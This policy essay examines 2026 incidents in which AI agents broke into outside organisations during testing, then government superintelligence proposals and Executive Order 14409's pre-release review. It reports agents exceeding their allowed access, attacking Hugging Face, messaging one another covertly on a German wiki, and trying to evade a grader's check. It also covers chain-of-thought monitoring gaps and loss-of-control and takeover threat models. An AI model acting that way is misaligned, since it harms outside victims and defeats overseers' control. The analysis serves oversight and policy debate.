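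Meta announced on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another organisation during a test. Meta blamed a setup mistake by Irregular, an outside testing company, according to CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cites a person familiar with the matter who said the model had also changed the victim's internal systems.

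| Date in 2026 | Developer | Setting | Harm | Days until the developer told the affected party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Anthropic | Test | Break-ins at outside organisations | At least 182 |
| April onwards (three cases) | Anthropic | Test | Stolen login details and data; 15 systems ran a malicious package | At least 88 for the earliest |
| 19 June | OpenAI | Training or test | Access to non-public government files | 83 |
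| 11 July | OpenAI | Test | Private data and login details taken from Hugging Face | 9 or 10 |
| Announced 5 August | Meta | Test | Break-in at another company | Unknown |

None of these models was serving customers at the time. The harm in the table came from developing and testing them, so a government that examines models only before release would have been too late to prevent any of it.

The true number of incidents is probably higher. The companies found most of these cases by searching old records, and Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 test runs, missed the January case. METR's list of earlier incidents, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, draws mostly on the companies' own publications, and METR warns that much worse ones may have gone unreported or unnoticed. In late September, Parekh (2026) wrote in *AI*, citing an Axios report, that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers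 were looking into tens of thousands of episodes. Many of those may turn out to be trivial.

### Warnings inside OpenAI

According to OpenAI, an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet against the rules. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had knocked out an internal service, the security team opened an investigation, blocked some of the agents' access and later rebuilt the service. The people leading that response did not know how significant the earlier observations were. Testing resumed within days, and the attack on Hugging Face followed.

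Another warning appeared outside the company, on a German wiki where OpenAI's agents had been writing messages to one another since 24 May. A moderator began deleting the messages in June. SiliconANGLE reports that visitors from OpenAI's network first appeared on the site on 21 June, and that the agents' edits stopped the next day. The public learned of this only in September, from Reuters. According to Fortune (2026), unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about the wiki for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured employees, but this does not rule out pressure from other executives.

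OpenAI said it had historically treated misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's wishes, "largely as a research question". In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, it said it had handled the Hugging Face case as a security incident because of the harm to outsiders, and had gone public the day after making the connection. This explanation fits the Hugging Face timeline but not the Medicare case, in which OpenAI knew of a break-in at a government agency for at least 29 days before telling the agency. Anthropic told its partner and began contacting the victims three days after finding its first three cases.

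Two people in safety-related roles also left the leading companies that autumn. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September and warned that AI could cause human extinction. *AISN #81* (Center for AI Safety, 2026) reports that he thought neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026). OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when needed.

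The resignations show that well-placed people distrusted how the companies handled risk. They are weaker evidence about the cause of any particular incident. A company can have a bad safety culture because it is racing, because it is growing too quickly to train its managers, or because its leaders don't believe the danger is real.

### Explanations other than competition

Faulty test environments explain much of what happened. Irregular, a contractor, was involved in every incident that Anthropic and Meta disclosed. It built the tests in all four of Anthropic's cases and worked on Meta's. OpenAI's agents also had a badly designed assignment. METR found that the agents that looked for ways to cheat had usually received tasks that were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another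 were among those 198.

A bad environment explains how a model reached a real target, but not why it kept attacking. In July, Anthropic called its cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but it later concluded that the models had also been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way, explaining away signs that they were on the real internet. Its researchers reran the Mythos 5 case from various points and edited the evidence the model saw. Clearer evidence that the target was real had little effect on the model's behavior, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

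Most of OpenAI's agents kept attacking Hugging Face after they had the answer they needed. They wrongly believed the grading program would also check how they had got the answer, and they were looking for a way around that check.

This persistence probably came at least partly from training. OpenAI found that one type of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that the training then reinforced it. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner whom Forlini quotes, argues that automated graders rewarded cheating they did not detect. Anthropic's results are less clear, because biased reasoning did not increase over the training runs it examined. Competition could still have contributed indirectly, since companies want agents that finish long tasks without help and customers will switch to whichever agent does this best, although a company with no rivals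 would also want to sell such agents.

Ordinary error is another possible cause. Staff mistakenly leave computers connected to the internet even in industries where nobody is racing, and large companies often fail to pass warnings between teams. The UK's AI Security Institute has no model to sell, yet OpenAI lists one of the institute's tests among several by outside evaluators in which OpenAI models went beyond the intended limits. The institute may have been working to a company's launch date, so haste could have contributed, but the case shows that commercial rivalry isn't necessary for this kind of accident.

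### Which precautions were missing

If competition was the cause, the missing precautions should mostly be slow or expensive ones, because a developer gains nothing by skipping a check that takes an afternoon. Anthropic and Meta failed to take easy precautions, which were to confirm that the test computers were offline and to read the logs now and then. Haste can also make people forget easy checks, but nobody would have chosen to skip these to get ahead of a rival.

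OpenAI's failure fits the competition explanation better. It already had software that reads a model's written reasoning and raises an alarm, and used it on many training runs and most of its internal programming agents, but not on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI calculates that the software's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. Monitoring uses computing power that could otherwise go to research, and OpenAI has since devoted much more computing power to monitoring. Stephen Casper, a public policy professor at Harvard, was surprised that OpenAI had apparently not been monitoring agents' whole sequences of actions, and told Scientific American that such monitoring should be standard.

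A simpler explanation is that both companies thought tests were harmless. Anthropic says that a test containing only fictional targets can appear low-risk, and both companies removed safeguards to measure what the models could do. If so, they misjudged the danger and would have done so even without competitors. This is the most likely explanation for the gap in monitoring, because OpenAI was already paying for the same protection elsewhere.

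OpenAI's pauses after the incidents are evidence against the strongest version of the competition argument, which holds that a company can never risk losing time to a rival. OpenAI paused part of its training, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. In an interview quoted by the blogger thezvi, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that it was "a good time to slow down" and that the company had paused training of its next model, Astra, for two weeks. By late September it had paused its most capable models again, according to Parekh. But OpenAI slowed down after its models had publicly attacked another company, when carrying on as before would also have hurt it. A pause in late May, when only its own staff knew of the problem, would have been much better evidence that competition wasn't affecting its decisions.

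### Evidence that would settle the question

Internal messages and schedules would be the most useful evidence of whether competition contributed. If an engineer asked for monitoring on the July tests and a manager refused because of a launch date, competition was a cause. If nobody asked, misjudgement is the more likely explanation. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and analysed more than a thousand of the agents' transcripts, relying heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable. Their scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation and its plans for improvement. They learned a great deal about why the agents behaved as they did, but little about why people let them. Anthropic has agreed to give METR wider access, including permission for its employees to share confidential information, so METR's review there could reveal more.

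The timing of accidents could also help show whether competition contributed to them. Most of OpenAI's published cases come from May and June, and it gave GPT-5.6 to its first outside partners on 26 June. A rush before the launch could explain this, but developers also run more tests before a launch, which produces more accidents even if each test is equally careful. Accidents per run is therefore a better measure. In Anthropic's first search, six of 141,006 runs involved a break-in, or about one in 23,500. If that rate rose in the weeks after a competitor's release and fell in quieter months, competition would be the natural explanation. The companies have the data to check this but have not published it.

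Better training can make accidents rarer even if competitive pressure doesn't ease. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 situation as a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. Anthropic was competing just as hard when it built the newer models. A 30% rate is still high, although the newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that the situation was simulated.

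Some of the companies' statements suggest that competition contributed to the incidents. After its investigation, Anthropic called for a coordinated, verifiable approach to pacing frontier development, and several companies later made joint pledges. Asking for coordination implies that a company finds it hard to slow down alone. But companies also have a reason to blame competition, because doing so spreads responsibility for an accident across the industry.

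Competition probably made these incidents somewhat more likely, by giving staff less time to check their work and by making powerful agents valuable sooner. There is currently no good evidence that it was the main cause of any of them.

### Competition between companies and between states

Even this modest conclusion is mostly about companies. Nothing in the disclosures suggests that US officials rushed a test or that anyone switched off a monitor for fear of Moonshot. OpenAI would have faced the same American rivals even if the US had held a longer lead over China.

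Premise 5 is about what a state risks by pursuing a lead, so these incidents bear on it only indirectly. A state that pursues its lead through competing companies also takes on the risks of their competition. It can reduce those risks with rules that apply to every domestic developer, so that none loses customers by being careful. Officials often cite rivalry with China as a reason not to make such rules. Rejecting rules for that reason could turn a commercial race into a national security problem, but showing that this happened in 2026 would take evidence that officials considered a particular safeguard and rejected it for fear of China.

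The incidents, whatever their cause, also created a risk of conflict between states. Australia, an American ally, responded to the Medicare breach with complaints and a taskforce. A rival government such as China's would have little reason to believe that an American company's agent had entered its health ministry by accident, particularly if the company took 83 days to explain. If that government retaliated with a similar intrusion, an unsupervised test could start a confrontation that neither side wanted.

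### Whether a slower developer would just move the accidents abroad

Supporters of an American lead reply that if American companies slow down, someone else will build the same agents a little later, with less care, and have the same accidents. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-weight ones, to have comparable abilities soon. American companies eventually published what went wrong, and OpenAI let outsiders investigate. Few leading Chinese labs publish safety test results, so a similar accident at a Chinese lab might never become public.

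The reply best supports having a careful developer go first. The first company to build a dangerous kind of agent learns how it fails, and others can read its report before they build their own. A Chinese lab that studies OpenAI's account knows to monitor its tests and keep its agents apart. This benefit depends on prompt and honest disclosure, which OpenAI provided for the Hugging Face incident but not for the Medicare or German wiki incidents.

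It is a much weaker argument against caution, because one developer's accident doesn't prevent another's. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face did nothing to stop Moonshot or Z.ai from running a careless test of their own. If American companies go fast and Chinese companies follow, both can cause accidents, and the American ones come sooner.

The reply also depends on the assumption that caution would end the US lead. Disconnecting test computers requires almost no resources, and monitoring every test uses some computing power. A two-week pause would use up only about 15% of December's 93-day lead. The United States could require all three and still be ahead. But during a halt of a year or more, Chinese developers could reach the frontier themselves, which would make the argument about less careful rivals much stronger.

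## Proposals for a government-built superintelligence

If private companies cannot reliably control their most powerful models, the government could build such models itself or direct the companies that do. This is the strongest form of public oversight, because the government can inspect a project it owns, change its plans or end it without passing a new law. Proposals range from government data centres for everyday public work to a crash programme for superintelligence. They bear on premise 4, that oversight can contain the risks without the country losing its lead, and on premise 3, because some supporters argue that a domestic developer is dependable only if the government owns it.

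### Three designs

The best-known proposal came in November 2024 from the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress. It called for a programme to develop AGI modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. This was the commission's top recommendation out of 32, according to MeriTalk. The government would sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the Pentagon would give the work a "DX" rating, which obliges suppliers to fill its orders before others. Despite the comparison with the Manhattan Project, the government would be closer to a customer than an owner. Martina and Tong (2024), in *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative*, noted that the commission gave no specific investment strategies. The commission also didn't say who could stop the programme.

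Harris and Harris (2025) made a much more detailed proposal in *America's Superintelligence Project*, after interviewing more than 100 specialists, including AI researchers, intelligence professionals and former special forces operators. They proposed that the Energy Department supervise the project and private labs do the daily work, because most of the energy and security specialists they asked doubted that the government could run it well. Investors would pay for making the AI more capable, in return for the profits from any models that were safe to sell. Taxpayers would pay for security, oversight and research on controlling the AI, which investors have little reason to fund.

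Sitaraman and Pascal would have government engineers run the public data centres and models, alongside the private industry. They would also apply three kinds of rule from utility law to the companies. The first would separate chip makers, cloud providers and model developers, much as American law once barred railroads from owning the coal companies whose coal they carried. The second would make each company serve all customers on equal terms, and the third would restrict foreign ownership. These rules address market power, and none would let the government stop a company from training a dangerous model.

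| | US–China Commission | Harris and Harris | Sitaraman and Pascal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who builds | Companies under contract | Private labs supervised by the Energy Department | Government staff, alongside private companies |
| Who pays | Congress | Investors for capability; taxpayers for security, control and oversight | Taxpayers for the public systems; investors for the private ones |
| Who can stop it | Not stated | Not stated | The president or Congress, for the public systems only |
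| Who watches the overseers | Not stated | Elected officials and protected whistleblowers | Congress, the courts, the media and independent privacy oversight |

Harris and Harris list three reasons to halt development: a serious security breach, evidence that a superintelligence would be too hard to control, and signs that oversight is failing. They don't say who would decide. This is a serious gap, because halting during a race may give China the lead, and whoever decides will face enormous pressure not to halt.

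### Security, speed and checks on power

Harris and Harris want the project to be secure, fast and accountable, and these aims conflict. A special forces operator told them that destroying a key part of a $2 billion data centre could cost less than $20,000, and the centre's security lead estimated that it would be offline for at least six months. Many of the parts in American data centres come from China, and replacing those suppliers would take years. Early research also suggested that existing data centres can't be made secure enough, so the project would need a new one. Yet in April 2025 they thought construction might have to begin within months, which would mean using parts that the project's own security staff don't trust.

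Accountability conflicts with both of the other aims. Checks take time, and secrecy reduces the number of people who know enough to object. Harris and Harris draw on the nuclear chain of command but admit the comparison is imperfect, because an officer with a nuclear missile can choose little more than where to aim and whether to fire, while someone with a superintelligence can ask it for anything. They suggest that nobody be allowed to use a highly persuasive model alone. They also want overseers to speak directly with researchers instead of relying on managers. OpenAI's experience in 2026 supports this, since an early warning about its agents did not reach the people who needed it.

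Government ownership would change some incentives. Sitaraman and Pascal argue that companies have commercial reasons to release a model too early, while government staff could study a dangerous one in a classified facility. They add that the government has decades of experience guarding nuclear weapons and disease samples. But a government racing China has its own reason to hurry, and secrets from the original Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. Sitaraman and Pascal's design also leaves American companies competing with one another. Harris and Harris would concentrate investment in a single project, which would reduce that competition but put far more power in one place.

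The best argument for public ownership under premise 3 is that it would make the government less dependent on private companies. Sitaraman and Pascal point to Elon Musk, who withheld his Starlink satellite service from a Ukrainian attack. The leaders of an AI company, even an American one, could similarly refuse to let officials use its model. A government-owned model would avoid this problem, and it could be useful for much official work without being the best in the world. But the government also has considerable power over private developers, as its 2026 actions against Anthropic show, so ownership isn't its only protection.

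### The Genesis Mission

In November 2025, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI. It is the closest the United States has come to any of these designs. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet*, the Energy Department will combine the supercomputers and data of its national laboratories, use them to build scientific models, and connect those models to robotic laboratories. Priorities include nuclear fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors. One project is supposed to simulate up to a billion electricity grid scenarios in 24 hours.

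The Genesis Mission is not a plan to build superintelligence, and it gives the government no new control over frontier companies. The Energy Department now says the mission will harness "Super Intelligence", which is just the administration's new name for AI. But the mission shares the commission's motive. In *Launching the Genesis Mission*, the White House order that created it, Trump described a "race for global technology dominance" in AI.

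After a year, the mission had 297 research projects at 369 institutions and its first supercomputer, according to the Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026). Its partners had committed $2.5 billion in AI tools and computing resources, up from the $800 million in support that the Department of Energy (2026) announced in July. These contributions include access to companies' models, so the mission leaves the government dependent on private AI. Sitaraman and Pascal criticised an earlier federal programme as not truly public for the same reason.

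Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, reports that both chambers of Congress rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office. A Senate committee proposed at most $467.8 million for the Genesis Mission's work in 2027. The mission's director, Darío Gil, said it was "limited by funding". Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, reports that Gil has also denied reports that he is diverting money from other research.

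By comparison, Harris and Harris cite a forecast that the largest cloud companies would spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, about 640 times the Senate figure. They expected a superintelligence project to cost significantly more than that each year. They thought Congress would probably not fund the whole project until AI was so obviously dangerous that it was too late to build a secure site. The Genesis budget suggests they were right to look for private money.

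### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence would defeat its own purpose. It accepts two assumptions that supporters of a race need. One is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, enough to overcome even a rival's nuclear weapons. The other is that governments understand this and put their own survival first. If both are true, the paper argues, a race would risk war, loss of control of the AI, and the end of democracy at home.

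The race could lead to war because a government that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has good reason to act before the other side's project succeeds. China might launch a cyberattack or a limited strike on American data centres and gamble that the United States would not respond with nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman see three ways such an attack might be avoided. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have no reason to race. The United States might hide its progress, but that is unlikely for such a large project. Finally, China might expect to win, but then the race would be too close to leave time for caution.

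This part of the argument is plausible but not conclusive, because governments can believe in superintelligence to different degrees. Chinese leaders could take it seriously enough to fund their own project but still doubt it enough not to attack a nuclear power. They could also try to steal the research, which is much less risky than war. Soviet spies learned about the original Manhattan Project, and the Soviet Union copied the bomb instead of attacking, although it was allied with the United States at the time.

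The argument about loss of control is stronger. An AI that could defeat the world's armed forces would be catastrophic if its developers lost control of it. Katzke and Futerman add that the AI would have to improve very quickly to give one state a decisive advantage, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress. That speed would leave researchers little time to check whether their control methods still worked. Developers were already struggling to control much weaker agents in 2026.

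A state might still choose to race. In one of their examples, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and that China has a 20% chance of building one if the United States holds back. It considers these outcomes equally disastrous, so it should build. But the example leaves out war. If the project also carried more than about an 11% chance of a disastrous war, the combined risk would exceed 20% (1 − 0.9 × 0.89 ≈ 0.2), and holding back would be safer. People who agree about how hard superintelligence is to control could therefore still disagree about racing if they expect different reactions from China.

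The third danger is a seizure of power at home, which would be possible even if the project succeeded. Katzke and Futerman's *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that whoever controlled an AI stronger than foreign armies would also be stronger than every domestic institution. Congress and the courts could not enforce their laws and rulings. The American military could already overpower Congress and has never done so, but a general who wanted to seize power would need thousands of soldiers to obey, and some would refuse. A superintelligence could remove the need for their cooperation. Katzke and Futerman suggest that it would need to put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, but nobody knows how to guarantee this.

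Harris and Harris largely agree about this danger. They warn that a political appointee in charge of the project could end up with more power than any leader in history. They add that a private company with a superintelligence would pose the same problem. The danger is therefore more a reason not to build superintelligence at all than a reason to prefer private companies to the government.

### Deterrence by sabotage

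In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang advise against a Manhattan Project for AI because it would be an obvious target for attack. They expect any state that tries to dominate through AI to face sabotage from its rivals, who might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks and eventually bomb data centres. They call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think the threat could keep the peace, since governments have little reason to start a project they know their rivals would wreck.

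The main objection to relying on sabotage for deterrence is that rivals may not see the danger in time. Sabotage has to happen before the other side succeeds, whereas a country with nuclear submarines can retaliate after an attack and so doesn't need to predict it. Satellites can spot a huge data centre, and everyone Harris and Harris consulted agreed that China would notice one. But satellites can't show how capable the AI inside is, or whether the building is used to serve ordinary customers.

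Katzke and Futerman admit that better algorithms could make a superintelligence project harder to recognise. Evidence from 2026 makes this more likely, because Kaplan credits better methods with most of the recent growth in AI capabilities. Rivals could watch a data centre for years and still miss the last steps to superintelligence, which might take a few months.

A government that feared acting too late might attack early, on weak evidence. Harris and Harris, who corresponded with Hendrycks about the idea, call the resulting balance of power "potentially unstable". Sabotage might also only delay a project, since a developer can keep copies of a model's weights somewhere safe. The threat of sabotage probably makes an open bid for dominance less attractive, but it is a poor defence against a fast or well-hidden one.

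### Whether both sides could hold back

Katzke and Futerman would prefer an agreement between the United States and China not to build superintelligence. They describe the situation as a *trust dilemma*, in which each state wants to hold back as long as the other does too. They illustrate it with these payoffs for each state:

| | The other state holds back | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
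| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

If *p* is the chance that the other state holds back, holding back is the better choice when 10*p* > 2*p* + (1 − *p*), which means *p* must be more than one in nine. With payoffs like these, even imperfect monitoring would provide enough trust for an agreement.

But the result depends on how bad officials think racing is. Officials who expect to keep control of their AI and don't expect an attack might value racing alone at 9 and both states racing at 5. They should hold back only if they are more than 83% sure that the other side will. If they valued racing alone at more than 10, they would race whatever the other side did. An agreement therefore becomes much easier once both governments are convinced that racing is very dangerous.

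Monitoring an agreement raises the same problem as sabotage, because each side has to recognise a superintelligence project. An agreement can make this easier by giving inspectors access that spies don't have. AI Frontiers suggests combining intelligence on energy use with outside auditors and chips that can report what they are doing. Harris and Harris also like the idea of such chips but think they are years away.

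### The defenders' replies

Harris and Harris argue that all of these dangers are reasons to want a longer lead. Like Anthropic, they think a lead gives developers time to be careful. They add that an American project could at least have democratic checks, while a Chinese one would answer only to Xi Jinping. But they concede that if the project came close to superintelligence before anyone could control it, continuing might do more harm than good. In that case, they would have the project build narrower tools. This position is fairly close to Katzke and Futerman's, and the main remaining disagreement is whether China would also hold back.

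They are very pessimistic on that question. They write that no national security professional they had spoken to took cooperation with China or Russia seriously. They cite Russia's violations of a nuclear missile treaty and China's unwillingness to discuss its growing nuclear arsenal. These are good reasons for strict verification, although people whose job is to prepare for conflict may be more pessimistic than most. The outlook for talks has improved a little since then, given the "joint guardrails" that Trump announced in November 2026.

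Harris and Harris also argue that forgoing a national project would not remove the risk of war, because China would feel just as threatened by a private American company close to superintelligence. This is a good reply to people who would leave superintelligence to companies, but not to those who want nobody to build it. Their plan would also increase the risk of war, because it includes operations to disrupt Chinese AI projects from the first day.

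Sitaraman and Pascal's proposal mostly avoids the Manhattan Trap because it doesn't depend on reaching superintelligence first. To the objection that regulation would help China win, they reply that AT&T was a heavily regulated monopoly when it funded Bell Labs' inventions. AT&T is one example from a slower industry, so it doesn't rule out that their rules would hold back AI development. Still, the government would need its own engineers and computers to check companies' claims about their models, and both would cost far less than a superintelligence project.

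## Executive Order 14409 and government review before release

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Under the order, AI companies can let the government examine models with unusual hacking ability before other organisations get them. The companies still build, own and sell the models, so this is a much lighter form of public oversight than a government-run project. Because it is the main form the United States has, it is the best available test of premise 4, that oversight can contain the risks without losing the lead.

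### How the review works

Most of the order's text, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns the defence of government networks and critical infrastructure. The Treasury, for example, has to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. One section deals with frontier models and describes a review in four steps:

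1. Officials develop classified tests of hacking ability and set the threshold at which a model counts as a *covered frontier model*.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks, decides which models pass the threshold, after consulting other officials.
3. The developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
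4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

Every step that involves a developer is voluntary. Thirty days is a maximum, so a company could offer two days and still take part.

The NSA breaks into foreign networks as well as defending American ones, so it has the expertise to judge a model's hacking ability but also has its own uses for the models. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that developers may not know in advance whether a model will cross a classified threshold. A foreign developer would have to give its model to the NSA to find out.

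The order does not mention CAISI, the government's main tester of AI models, although its parent agency, NIST, has a consulting role. Anthropic and OpenAI had let CAISI test their models before release since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements in May, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). A person familiar with the matter told Axios that CAISI had to take down its announcement of new agreements while the White House worked on the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials also told CAISI to pause its public reports on models. CAISI kept testing, however, and played a central part in the first big case.

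### What the 30 days measure

The 30-day period ends when the developer releases the model to other trusted partners, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight* explains. Much press coverage, including Gao's (2026) Chinese business report *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, instead describes it as a period before public release. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) refers loosely to "30 days before they're released".

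The order's text provides for two stages, in which the government gets the model first and the partners get it later. Suppose a company gives a model to the government and 20 banks on the same day, and to the public 30 days later. On the common reading, the company has given the government the full period, but under the text it has given the government no head start over the banks. The text also sets no limit on the second stage, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days.

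An earlier draft of the order allowed up to 90 days. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that Trump abandoned a planned signing in May and that the order was delayed for weeks by disagreements over how strict and how mandatory the programme should be. The fullest account of the change is *美发布新版人工智能行政令* (2026), in the Chinese military newspaper China National Defense News, which reports that some people in the industry pressed for 14 days and the White House settled on 30 as a compromise. The LessWrong post *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing* calls the cut probably a good change because 90 days is longer than an entire product cycle.

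Ninety days would also have been nearly as long as the 93-day lead that Raschka measured in December, and thirty days is about a third of that lead. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that restrictions on releases could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models.

The review probably shortens the lead by less than a third. Companies already spend weeks testing a model before they sell it, and the government can do its tests at the same time. If every model waits 30 days while its developer keeps working on the next one, each American release comes 30 days later than it would have, but the delay doesn't grow from one model to the next. A later release also means Chinese labs start distilling the model later. A mandatory 90-day wait could have done much more damage, because companies might have been ready to sell a better model before the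 first one came out.

### GPT-5.6 as the first case

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was ready before the framework for these reviews existed. In late June, the White House's cyber and science offices asked OpenAI to give the model only to partners the government approved. Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Axios's source said officials made the request because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

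The limited preview began on 26 June with around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). McNeal's *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (2026) cites a report by The Information that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". OpenAI's public account, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, was milder, saying that the company had limited the preview at the government's request and had told officials which partners were taking part. OpenAI objected to making such a process the "long-term default", saying that the process kept the best tools from ordinary users and network defenders.

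OpenAI's tests give some support to both sides. On one test of exploit development, the strongest version of GPT-5.6 was competitive with Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much text. When OpenAI tested it on Firefox and Chromium, the software underlying Chrome, the model found flaws and the building blocks of exploits but did not assemble a complete working attack by itself.

CAISI ran more tests during the preview, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. By 8 July the government had cleared the model for wide release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and OpenAI released it the next day. The public got the model 13 days after the partners did, a delay equal to about 14% of December's lead.

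The delay was short, but it is hard to tell what it achieved. Neither OpenAI's announcement nor Axios' reporting describes a finding that led to a change in the model or its safeguards. The sequence also differed from the one in the order. A full 30 days of government access before 26 June would have had to begin on 27 May, six days before Trump signed the order. Some of CAISI's tests also took place when partners already had the model. The GPT-5.6 case therefore shows that a company and the government can agree on a short delay, but it is weak evidence about how well the finished framework would catch a dangerous model.

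### The unpublished framework

The White House completed the framework by its 1 August deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Officials reviewed it with more than ten companies on 4 August but did not publish it. One official told Axios that unclassified information did not have to go to everyone. According to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026), other defenders of the secrecy cited national security and said the document was still changing.

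*Scoop* (2026), an Axios report, describes some of the framework's contents, based on accounts from people briefed on the meetings. The framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either criterion. During the government's review, the developer would limit its employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it. These measures would make the model harder to steal when it is especially valuable to a thief.

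More than 25 groups from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials had largely left smaller and open-source developers out of the briefings. A start-up that missed them may not volunteer for a review it knows little about, a worry that people in the industry raised in Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it. The government had not made clear whether foreign governments could be trusted partners, which matters to allies that have no frontier models.

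Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours new technology, told The Daily Signal that there may be good reasons to classify the tests but none to hide how the programme works. This is the right distinction, because developers could train their models on published test questions, and attackers could learn from them which abilities the government worries about most. Publishing the rules on who may see a model, or how a developer can dispute a designation, carries much less of that risk.

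### Risks that a hacking test can miss

Biden's 2024 memorandum called for testing for several kinds of danger, but Trump's order covers only hacking. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a shift from AI safety, such as whether a model's values match human ones, towards security against threats like cyberattacks.

A hacking threshold only roughly identifies the models that pose a biological risk. General-purpose models that are good at hacking are often good at biology too, and OpenAI reported gains in both for GPT-5.6. So the government will probably get early access to most of the models that could help someone make a biological weapon. But the order doesn't require anyone to test them for that, and it could miss a specialised biology model. A developer could also remove hacking material from training, as Moonshot did with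 Kimi K3.1 Pro, and end up below the threshold with the model's knowledge of biology intact. CAISI can examine other dangers under its own agreements. The phrase "national security risks" in the reported framework is broad enough to include them, but officials haven't published a definition, so outsiders can't tell whether it does.

Hacking ability also matters for loss of control, because a model acting against its developer's wishes could use it to break out of a test or copy itself elsewhere. But a test of hacking ability doesn't measure how likely the model is to try. Anthropic's recreation of one of the 2026 incidents showed that some models are much more likely to do harm than others, and models that differ in this way could still score the same on a hacking test. Three days after signing the order, Trump told national security agencies to ensure that their AI systems are "reliable,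 robust, steerable, and controllable", but this applies to systems the agencies adopt, not to everything a company builds.

The largest gap in government review is models that a company uses only internally. A developer can ask the government to assess a model still under development, but the period of government access is tied to a planned release to partners, so it never begins if the company keeps the model to itself. Axios reported that officials also encouraged companies to submit versions as close to public release as possible. The agent incidents of 2026 exposed this gap. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, two days after GPT-5.6 went on general sale. A company may also have good commercial reasons to keep a strong model private for months while using it to build the next one.

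Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, reported in August that open-weight models would be exempt from review, although The Daily Signal reported that officials were considering extending review to them. The exemption probably adds little risk for now, because American open-weight models are weaker than Kimi and an attacker can already download something stronger from China. If American open models caught up, reviewing them before release would become much more valuable than reviewing closed ones, because a developer can't recall an open-weight model after releasing it.

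### Whether this is licensing without a statute

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration has created a de facto licensing system. On its account, the White House now decides, without explicit authority from Congress, what standards a frontier model must meet, who may have early access and when the company may release it to the public. Its main evidence is what happened after Trump signed the order. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market. Two weeks later, OpenAI accepted a limited release it didn't want.

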